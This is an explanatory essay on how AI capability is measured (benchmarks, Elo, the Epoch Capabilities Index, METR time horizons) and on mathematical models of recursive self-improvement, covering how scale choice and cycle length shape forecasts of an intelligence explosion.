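### Measures meant for people and machines alike

A measure that isn't based on how people rank against each other might avoid these problems. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six definitions, including success at complex problems, learning efficiency and the ability to predict, and finds that none is widely accepted. Chen prefers a version of the prediction definition that adds the ability to benefit from accurate predictions. Three older lines of work come closer to supplying a unit.

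The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most general one in 2007. Their universal intelligence is an agent's average success across every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^–K(μ) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. The definition applies to people, animals and machines, but no general method can calculate K, and the weights depend on the programming language used. The total also can't exceed 1, so even during an intelligence explosion, an agent that scored 0.5 could at most double its score.

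José Hernández-Orallo has spent much of his career trying to turn such ideas into practical tests. In 2010 he and David Dowe replaced K with a quantity that a computer can calculate, and described a test that adjusts its difficulty to the test-taker. An early trial was discouraging, because a simple learning program did about as well as the human volunteers. Hernández-Orallo later proposed measuring ability by the difficulty of the tasks someone can handle, and difficulty by the computation needed to find a solution. On a logarithmic scale, each extra unit of difficulty doubles the computation needed.

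Of the three, this is the nearest to a unit in which a daily rate would make sense, but the rate would be very different from the fictional one. A machine that relied on search alone would need to double its computing power for each unit it gained, so gaining 300 units in a day would require 2^300 times as much, a number with 91 digits. A machine that found better methods could use less. The larger problem is that researchers can calculate the required search for artificial puzzles but not for most useful work, such as designing a better computer chip.

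In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that tests should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. By this standard, someone who learns a game in ten minutes is more intelligent than a program that needs a million practice rounds to play equally well. Chollet's formal definition also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so researchers use his ARC puzzles instead. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, and people can solve essentially all of them.

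In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra, but the same model scored 62.7 percent in the benchmark's standard setup. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the scores differed because the first setup let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, while the standard setup erased it. Scores on this test of learning therefore depend partly on how much the testers let the model retain.

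Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that, in the first setup, Astra also needed 51.7 percent fewer moves per level than people did on average. Moves have a true zero, so "half as many moves" has a clear meaning that "twice the IQ" lacks. But no player can finish a game in fewer moves than its shortest solution, so this kind of progress also has a limit. Researchers who want to follow AI over several years therefore mostly use scales built for AI, such as time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a system can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score fitted to many benchmarks.

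## Scales built for AI, and how they shape the growth curve

Every scale for AI systems starts, like an IQ test, with a record of which questions or tasks a system got right. Researchers can turn that record into a number in several ways. The same progress can look steady on one scale, explosive on another and stalled on a third, so any growth rate depends on the choice of scale.

### Percentage scores

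The simplest scale is the percentage of correct answers on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks given to many models. MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020, covers subjects from genetics to international law, and random guessing scores about 25 percent. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists scores of 32.4 percent for GPT-2, 43.9 for GPT-3, 86.4 for GPT-4, 88.7 for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2 for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. AI companies stopped reporting MMLU scores once the best models came this close to the maximum, the point at which researchers call a benchmark saturated.

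The small gains after GPT-4 don't show that progress slowed, because scores were already close to the maximum. The scale can also hide differences at the bottom. GPT-2 was much more capable than the first GPT, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

Researchers replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, but scores on the two aren't on the same scale. GPT-3 got 43.9 percent on MMLU, and in early 2026 Gemini 3.1 got 44.7 percent on a harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini's result is plainly better, but the percentages don't show by how much.

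### Elo ratings

Chess federations have a similar problem, since players improve over the years and face different opponents. They use a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. Leaving draws aside, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating – A's rating) / 400))

A player with a 100-point lead should win 64 percent of games. A 200-point lead raises that to 76 percent, and a 400-point lead to 91 percent, or odds of ten to one. After each game, the player who did better than predicted takes points from the other, so the ratings gradually come to match the results. Researchers rate chess and Go programs this way, and also chatbots, by asking people which of two answers they prefer.

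Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength, from a statistical model called Bradley-Terry. The odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths, so a player with three times an opponent's strength wins three games for each one lost. Strength has a true zero, at which a player never wins, but Elo ratings do not, since adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged.

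Some papers describe progress in computer chess as merely linear, which is roughly true of the ratings. But if a program gains 50 rating points a year, its strength grows by a third each year and tenfold in eight years, which is exponential growth. Both descriptions fit the same games, and Ord finds it unclear which is better.

A strength rating also measures only how often a player wins. Two programs that never make a losing mistake will draw all their games and end up with the same rating, even if one would find better moves in a difficult position. A chatbot's rating depends on which answers people like, and those answers are sometimes wrong.

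### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI uses a similar idea to combine many benchmarks into one score, with benchmarks taking the place of opponents. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the method of Ho and colleagues, which rests on this formula:

P = σ(a(θ – b))

Here P is a model's score on a benchmark as a fraction, θ (theta) is the model's capability, and b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, a, is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^–x) is the logistic curve. When the slope is 1, the formula is the Rasch model.

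Psychologists usually apply the formula to single questions, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does for a separate index of mathematical ability. For the general index, Ho and colleagues treated each benchmark as one question, because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose, for example, that an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and that both it and a harder benchmark have a slope of 1.

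- Model A scores 50 percent on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0.
- Model B scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2.
- Model B also scores 27 percent on the hard benchmark. That puts it one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, which must be 3.
- Model C takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50 percent, so its capability is 3.

Model C is therefore three units above Model A, and the formula predicts that Model C would score 95 percent on the easy benchmark. The result depends on the slope. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, Model B's score of 27 percent would imply a difficulty of 2.5, and Model C's capability would also be 2.5.

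Nobody knows the slopes in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them along with the capabilities and difficulties. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings, and used a computer to adjust the three sets of numbers together until the predicted scores came as close as possible to the real ones.

This means the scale's zero and unit can be chosen freely. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a simple conversion would put GPT-4 at about 125. GPT-5's score is therefore 66 percent higher than GPT-4's on the first scale but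 about 20 percent higher on the second. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales, so o1-mini is about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on each.

Even the differences between models depend on the assumed curve. Another curve might fit the scores about as well as the logistic one but space the models differently, just as the spacing of IQ points depends on the normal curve.

The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), it draws on tests of coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and work as an agent. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even if every answer stayed the same. A single number also hides specialization. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, while several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 results, the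 predictions explained an average of 81 percent of the variation in scores. The index summarizes benchmark performance well, though its units have no meaning outside the benchmarks.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that everyone knows: working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR calculates it in five steps:

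1. Researchers assemble tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set from January 2026 has 228, ranging from one second to about 30 hours of human work. A computer can score every answer.
2. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If there are no reliable times for a task, METR generally estimates its length.
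3. The AI system attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check for cheating.
4. Researchers fit the curve P = σ(β(log h – log t)), where t is the task's length, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the horizon.
5. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

This is the ECI formula with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. Here the difficulties come mainly from timing people on the tasks, whereas Ho and colleagues had to infer them from the AI systems' scores.

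If a model has a horizon of four hours and a β of 1, its odds of success are h/t. On an eight-hour task, the odds are one to two, or 33 percent. On a one-hour task they are four to one, or 80 percent, so the model's 80 percent horizon is one hour. With a β of 0.5, the 80 percent horizon would be 15 minutes.

A model with a 50 percent success rate on tasks of a given length may complete some of them every time and fail others every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

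People often read more into these figures than METR intends. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a clarification by Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original work. An AI system with a four-hour horizon usually finishes a four-hour task much faster than a person, so the horizon isn't the length of time it can work alone. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more, so people can't hand over every task shorter than four hours. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work that AI can automate. The system may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

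The horizon also varies widely by type of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method outside software, including to self-driving and computer use. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, and METR compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* stresses other differences that METR had already listed: a computer scores the results, no task involves dealing with other agents, and mistakes are rarely costly. Automatic scoring can overstate success. METR's *Notes* describes a check in which software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written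 changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

Records of real work suggest a much shorter horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam analyzed figures that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 about AI use by their own staff. The systems succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long. The companies' tasks and standards of success differ from METR's, so both results can be correct, but a figure from one setting doesn't reliably predict performance in the other.

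Time horizons become very imprecise when a model can do nearly all the tasks. METR estimates the uncertainty by repeating the calculation many times with randomly drawn tasks and attempts. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the result to 8 or 20 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It has human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more. Timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could take weeks away from other work to do it.

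The fitted curve adds some uncertainty. In an analysis by Alexander Barry, METR (2026) counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, and the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. It fell despite the better results because the occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which moved its 50 percent point toward longer tasks. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent.

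Kwa argues that these errors matter much less for the long-term trend than for any one model. Horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude since 2019, so a twofold error at either end changes the slope very little.

### One series on four scales

Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict METR's time horizons well, explaining 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The conversion is

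time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69θ – 4.58)

They also estimated that the capability of the best models was rising by about 0.55 units a year. The table below illustrates how this progress would look on several scales, starting at GPT-4's capability of 1.60 and adding 0.55 each year. The middle columns are for an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.70 and a slope of 4.

| Year | Capability (θ) | Benchmark score | Odds of a correct answer | Time horizon |
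|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1% | 1 to 81 | 4 minutes |
| 1 | 2.15 | 10% | 1 to 9 | 29 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 3.6 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 90% | 9 to 1 | 28 hours |
| 4 | 3.80 | 99% | 81 to 1 | 210 hours |

Capability rises in a straight line. The benchmark score rises slowly, then quickly for two years, and then levels off. The odds grow ninefold each year and the time horizon grows 7.6-fold, so both grow exponentially. Someone who saw only one column could honestly report steady progress, a surge followed by a stall, or runaway growth, depending on the column.

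More data wouldn't show which column is right, because each can be calculated from any of the others. The best choice depends on the question. An employer deciding how big a job to give an AI system needs hours. But hours are a strange measure of general capability. The horizon grows by 182 hours in the last year of the table, more than six times as much as in all of AI history up to then. That makes sense for task length, but treating hours as a measure of intelligence would mean that AI gained more in that year than in its entire history before it.

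Whether growth is exponential depends on the scale. Epoch AI fits curves to the logarithm of time horizons, so an exponential curve in its analysis is a double exponential in hours.

The shape of growth can be hard to identify even after choosing a scale. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting sudden accelerations. On artificial data that contained none, it raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the time horizon results, found that four shapes of growth fitted equally well but gave different forecasts. The horizon would reach 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 with a straight line, but could do so as early as July 2028 with a quadratic curve.

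### What survives a change of scale

Some conclusions hold on any sensible scale. For example, converting ECI scores to another scale doesn't change which of two models ranks higher, as long as the conversion preserves order. Ord asks which conclusions about the speed of growth are equally robust.

Whether growth is super-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising, depends on the scale. Suppose a time horizon goes from 2 minutes to 4, 16, 128 and 2,048. Its growth rate rises from 100 percent to 1,500 percent per step. The base-2 logarithms of the same numbers are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11, and their growth rate falls from 100 percent to 57 percent. A claim that AI progress is super-exponential therefore means little without a stated scale.

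Singular growth, which in a mathematical model reaches infinity at a finite date, is more robust to a change of measure. If a quantity becomes infinite on some date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date. Ord calls two measures "similar" if unlimited growth in either implies unlimited growth in the other. Growth that is singular on one measure is singular on every similar measure. A percentage score isn't similar to a time horizon, because it can't go above 100.

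Comparisons of time also don't depend on the scale. Ord imagines AI making progress ten times as fast, so that each year brings what people alone would have achieved in a decade. The speedup would be tenfold whether progress was measured in Elo points, ECI points or hours, because it compares how long two processes take to make the same progress. Ord warns that such a speedup could be dangerous even if the shape of the growth curve never changed.

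### An infinite time horizon

A measure can reach infinity when the system it measures has improved only slightly. Engineers often describe a machine's reliability by its mean time between failures. A system that gets 90 percent of its steps right makes a mistake every 10 steps on average. At 99 percent it makes one every 100 steps, and at 99.9 percent one every 1,000. At 100 percent it makes no mistakes, so the mean time between failures is infinite.

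Ord compares this to an episode in black hole physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole, from 1916, contained an infinity at the edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates.

METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like a mean time between failures. If a system had the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, its 50 percent horizon would be about 0.69 times its mean time between failures. A system that could complete tasks of this kind perfectly, however long they were, would have an infinite horizon. But it could still be poor at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing power.

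Kwa sees a good argument that an artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, and that horizon growth must therefore eventually become super-exponential. This is compatible with Ord's point, because a system might have an infinite horizon without being generally intelligent, even if every general intelligence has one.

### What a growth rate has to specify

A growth rate is meaningful only with a stated scale and set of tasks. The same progress can be 0.55 units a year or 7.6-fold a year, depending on the scale. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, though neither model had changed.

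The human baseline can matter even more. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses a different definition of the horizon, as the task length at which an AI system's success rate crosses that of people. By that definition, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was more than 800,000 years. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon would be 35.9 minutes.

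A growth rate is incomplete without its period and uncertainty. METR's revised data give a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, but 89 days for those released since 2024. Stated in full, the first figure means that from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the length of software task that the best AI models could complete with 50 percent success doubled about every 131 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. The tasks come from METR's January 2026 set, and their length is the time that skilled people new to the project needed to complete them.

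## Mathematical models of self-improvement

Self-improvement could make AI capability grow at a different rate from the one measured in the past, because better AI systems would do more of the research that produces the next ones. To estimate how much the rate would change, researchers need the two quantities that Good left unspecified: the gain from each cycle of self-improvement and the length of a cycle.

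### The arguments in words

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's few sentences into an argument with three premises:

1. There will be AI, a machine at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, a machine more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

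Each premise holds only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. A nuclear war could stop them, and so could a decision not to build such machines. Good's reasoning supports the third premise. Chalmers cautiously takes "soon" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would be reasonable for the last step. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still expect the step from AI to AI++ to take forty years. Chalmers also assumes, for simplicity, that every system has an intelligence value comparable with any other's.

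Yudkowsky approaches the speed of self-improvement by asking about returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much smarter a system becomes by using its own thinking to improve itself. If the returns are poor, self-improvement would "fizzle". Many problems in computer science need exponentially more work for each equal gain, so returns might be logarithmic. On a base-10 logarithm, a system that puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself gains 3 units. If it then puts in 1,003 units, it gains 3.001, and further rounds would barely change that figure.

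Yudkowsky's case for an "explosion" starts from human evolution. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the returns on better brains had apparently not fallen sharply. He admits that this is a drastic simplification, and it is weak evidence about what engineers would achieve. His stronger point is that people have never been able to use scientific advances to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, while an AI system could rewrite its software or move to more computers without waiting for a new chip factory. Human history may therefore be a poor guide to how fast such a system would improve.

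"Combustion" lies between these cases: AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, but no single system races ahead. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson, though without Hanson's confirmation. In their late 2008 debate, Hanson argued that progress comes from many innovations, most of them small, which spread from one firm to another, and that a machine working alone on itself would have to outdo all of them together. Growth is still fast in Hanson's model, where the world economy doubles within months.

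Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, added in 2018 that a machine excellent at improving AI will follow machines that are only fair at it, which will already have sped up research and used up the easiest improvements. He expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled within a single year. Events have supported the order he predicted, since AI systems were helping to write their successors' code well before any of them could do the whole job. But his argument and Hanson's are about how suddenly the acceleration would begin and how widely it would spread, and neither sets a limit on the speed it could eventually reach.

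### From a ratio to an equation

In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom boiled the dispute down to a ratio. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the book, gives it as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom also classified transitions from human-level machines to superintelligence by how long they take. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The growth of the machine that gains hundreds of IQ points a day would be a fast takeoff.

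The ratio becomes a usable equation if effort and difficulty both depend on how capable the system already is. Let A be some measure of capability, and suppose that effort grows in proportion to A^a and difficulty in proportion to A^b. Then

dA/dt = kA^p, where p = a – b

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, and k is a constant that sets the time scale. Ord, who writes the exponent as r, explains that economists like this form because changing the exponent alone can produce anything from near-stagnation to explosion.

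The exponent determines how long each doubling of A takes compared with the one before. When A doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2^p, but the next doubling requires twice as large an increase, so it takes 2^(1–p) times as long. If p is 0.5, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the last. If p is 1, they all take the same time, and if p is 1.5, each takes 29 percent less time than the last. The table shows three systems that start at a capability of 1 and at the same speed, with k set to 1 per year.

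| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 7.4 | infinite |

With p at 0.5, growth continues but its percentage rate keeps falling. With p at exactly 1, growth is exponential. With p at 1.5, growth is singular, meaning that modeled capability becomes infinite at a finite time. Successive doublings take 7.0, 5.0, 3.5 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 24 months. After one year, the three systems are still within a factor of two of one another, so an observer would have little warning of how far they will later diverge.

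Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. He considers the equation a good model if it fits better than simple alternatives over some period, and capability can grow a lot even in a short one. In the last column, it rises 2,500-fold in the six months before the 1.99-year mark. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study. In finite systems, friction usually turns such growth into an S-curve well before the critical date, though nobody knows at what point that would happen in automated AI research.

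Growth can also be super-exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises in proportion to the logarithm of A because researchers learn a little from one another. Then dA/dt = kA log A, and A grows as the exponential of an exponential but is finite on every date. Ord points out that if a company reported that its models had improved by 10, 20 and 30 percent in successive months, the growth would be super-exponential. If that pattern continued, it would still not reach infinity on any date.

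### Diminishing returns and AI labor

Research tends to get harder as it goes on. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones built this into a model of economic growth that researchers now apply to AI:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1–β)

For AI, A is usually algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is their basic productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the staff raises output by 62 percent instead of 100. β (beta) is how quickly good ideas run out. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by 29 percent. The exponent on A is 1 – β, which is always less than 1, so with a fixed staff the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

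AI labor can reverse this. If AI systems do the research, the number of researchers depends on how many of them the available computers can run. That makes L equal to C × A, where C is computing power, because doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ–β)

Now the exponent is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, the exponent rises from 0.5 to 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency takes 41 percent longer than the last with a human staff, but 13 percent less time with an AI staff. Full automation is not enough to produce an explosion, however. If β is 0.9, the exponent is only 0.8, and each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last.

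Researchers who try to measure this usually report the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In this model r equals λ/β, and it exceeds 1 exactly when the exponent does. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites a central estimate of 1.2 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which leaves both outcomes open. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter, not just cheaper to run.

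The assumption that twice the efficiency means twice the research labor is convenient, but it may be wrong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replace it with links that one could measure separately. They describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1 percent. There are three:

- x: from algorithmic efficiency directly to the speed of further efficiency gains
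- y: from efficiency to AI capability
- z: from AI capability to the speed of efficiency gains

Acceleration sustains itself, without more staff or computing power, if x + yz is greater than 1. If x is 0.5, y is 0.8 and z is 0.5, the total is 0.9 and progress dies out. If AI systems become more useful in research and z rises to 0.7, the total is 1.06 and progress speeds up. Because y and z are multiplied together, a low value of either one limits progress even when the other is high. For example, a shortage of computing power for experiments would keep z low even for a brilliant AI researcher.

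The elasticities can change over time, so acceleration could come in spurts. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues puts the self-improvement loop below the threshold for now. They estimate that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by about 9 percent, and that reaching the threshold would require a gain of at least 15 percent per point. They also find that the gain per point has been growing.

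### Why the length of a cycle matters

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. Somebody has to find, build in and test each improvement before it can contribute to the next. The time this takes is called the generation time, and Ord argues that it determines whether singular growth is possible.

Suppose a system completes one cycle a month, and each cycle adds the square of its current capability. Starting from 1, its capability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Its monthly growth rate rises from 100 percent in the first month to more than 180,000 percent in the fifth. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A^2, reaches infinity after one month, when the stepwise system has only reached 2. The stepwise system never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of cycles fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The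 same holds if cycles get shorter but can't go below some minimum length, even one second.

Singular growth therefore requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the cycles must shrink quickly enough for their total length to stay finite. Cycles of 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a month, and so on, shrink too slowly. A thousand of them take 7.5 months, a million take 14.4, and the total has no limit. Cycles of 1 month, then 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 of a month, and so on, shrink fast enough, because all of them together take less than 1.65 months. The roboticist Hans Moravec found this threshold in an early model of computers that speed up their own development. Growth in his model was singular if the tenth generation of machines was 100 times as fast as the first and the hundredth was 10,000 times as fast, but not if they were only 10 and 100 times as fast.

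Ord proves that growth in steps is singular exactly when the cycle times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Exceeding one condition by far doesn't make up for missing the other. If the cycle times add up to 1.65 months, a system that gains only one point per cycle passes every level within that time. A system that multiplies its capability a billionfold in every monthly cycle doesn't pass every level in any finite time, because its cycle times add up to an infinite total.

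The doubling time can't be used in place of the generation time here. In the example that grows from 1 to 3,263,442 in five months, the doubling time shrinks toward zero while each cycle still takes a month. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report how long their cycles take, especially for the main stages of training.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described the classic example of shrinking cycles in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research that makes this happen. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year. The doubling after that takes half a year, then a quarter, and

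2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, this is the basic equation with an exponent of 2.

Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since a faster mind is not necessarily more intelligent. Both could also happen at the same time. If each generation were twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the machines would be about 1,000 times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent after ten generations, and both figures would exceed any finite level by the end of the fourth year.

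Even in this extreme case, doublings take more than a day until very near the end. The first ten take all but the last 34 hours of the four years, and the eleventh is the first to take less than a day. A minimum cycle time would prevent doublings that fast. If nobody could produce a new generation of computers in less than a month, the doubling time would stop halving after the fifth doubling, almost four years in. Growth would then be only exponential, though still extremely fast at one doubling a month, or about 4,000-fold a year.

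Ord thinks a real explosion might follow a similar course. Growth would begin at the exponential rate of human research and speed up as AI shortened the research cycles. Once the cycles could get no shorter, growth would settle at a much faster exponential rate, until capability approached a ceiling and leveled off.

### How long real cycles take

For AI to gain hundreds of IQ points a day, each cycle of self-improvement would have to take a day or less, or take longer and produce enormous gains. Ord gives durations for the main ways of improving AI, as do Davidson and colleagues.

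| What changes | Time for one cycle | What a cycle can improve |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and scaffolds | Seconds to a day | The use of an existing model |
| Fine-tuning | Much less than a full training run | The behavior and skills of an existing model |
| Full training run | About 3 months in 2025 | The whole model |
| Chip design | Weeks to start production, about a year to match the existing stock | Computing power per chip |
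| Chip factories | Years | The number of chips |
| A new way of printing chips | Decades | The limits of chip technology |

Only the changes in the first row, and perhaps some fine-tuning, could build on one another within a day. A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it instructions, memory and tools, and an AI system can rewrite one in seconds. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025) treats both scaffold changes and methods that make a finished model cheaper to run as instantaneous.

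The gains from these quick changes are limited, however. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that selected improvements made after training were worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), or between two and five doublings. At one doubling a day, those gains would be used up in less than a week, and the system would then need another improvement of the same size to keep that pace. A better AI system might find more such improvements, but Ord considers it very unlikely that a fixed model could keep improving for long just by redesigning its own scaffold.

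Lasting growth at a daily pace would therefore require full training runs that take no more than a day. Forethought explains that developers can use a doubling of efficiency either to train a better model in the same time or to train an equally good one in half the time. Cutting a 100-day run to one day would use up almost seven doublings without improving the model. Developers would also have to spread the training over enough chips at once, and they would have no time left for testing.

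Chips take longer still. Davidson and colleagues think factories might one day copy themselves very quickly, and cite fruit flies as evidence. A fly grows from egg to adult in about a week and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a fly population can double its total brain tissue in days. Davidson and colleagues concede that fly brains can't run arbitrary software, and that machines able to make general-purpose chips might not multiply as fast.

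They conclude that effective compute could conceivably double every day or so, about a hundred times as fast as in recent years. They offer this as a theoretical limit, not a forecast. Their estimates of how much effective compute can grow imply that such a pace would not last long. They guess that software could improve by a factor of about 10^12, or 40 doublings, before reaching physical limits. Better chips might add a factor of 10^6, and more chips another 10^5 without capturing sunlight in space. Together these gains make 76 doublings, which would take eleven weeks at one doubling a day. At that pace, effective compute would grow as much every ten days as it did from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

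Davidson and colleagues now think Bostrom's fast takeoff, lasting minutes to days, is very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training takes months. They are more interested in mixed scenarios, such as one in which a quick software explosion stops after a thousandfold gain and the next surge comes years later, once there are better chips and new factories.

### Simulated explosions

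Forethought used two simple spreadsheet models to test how much training time matters. Both begin on the day AI takes over all AI research, when software efficiency is doubling roughly once a month, about ten times as fast as in 2025. In one model, every improvement takes effect immediately. In the other, half of the computing power goes into continually retraining the AI, and an improvement affects only the training done after it is discovered. Both models calculate the number of months until capability becomes infinite.

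| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace of progress | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 100 days | Retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

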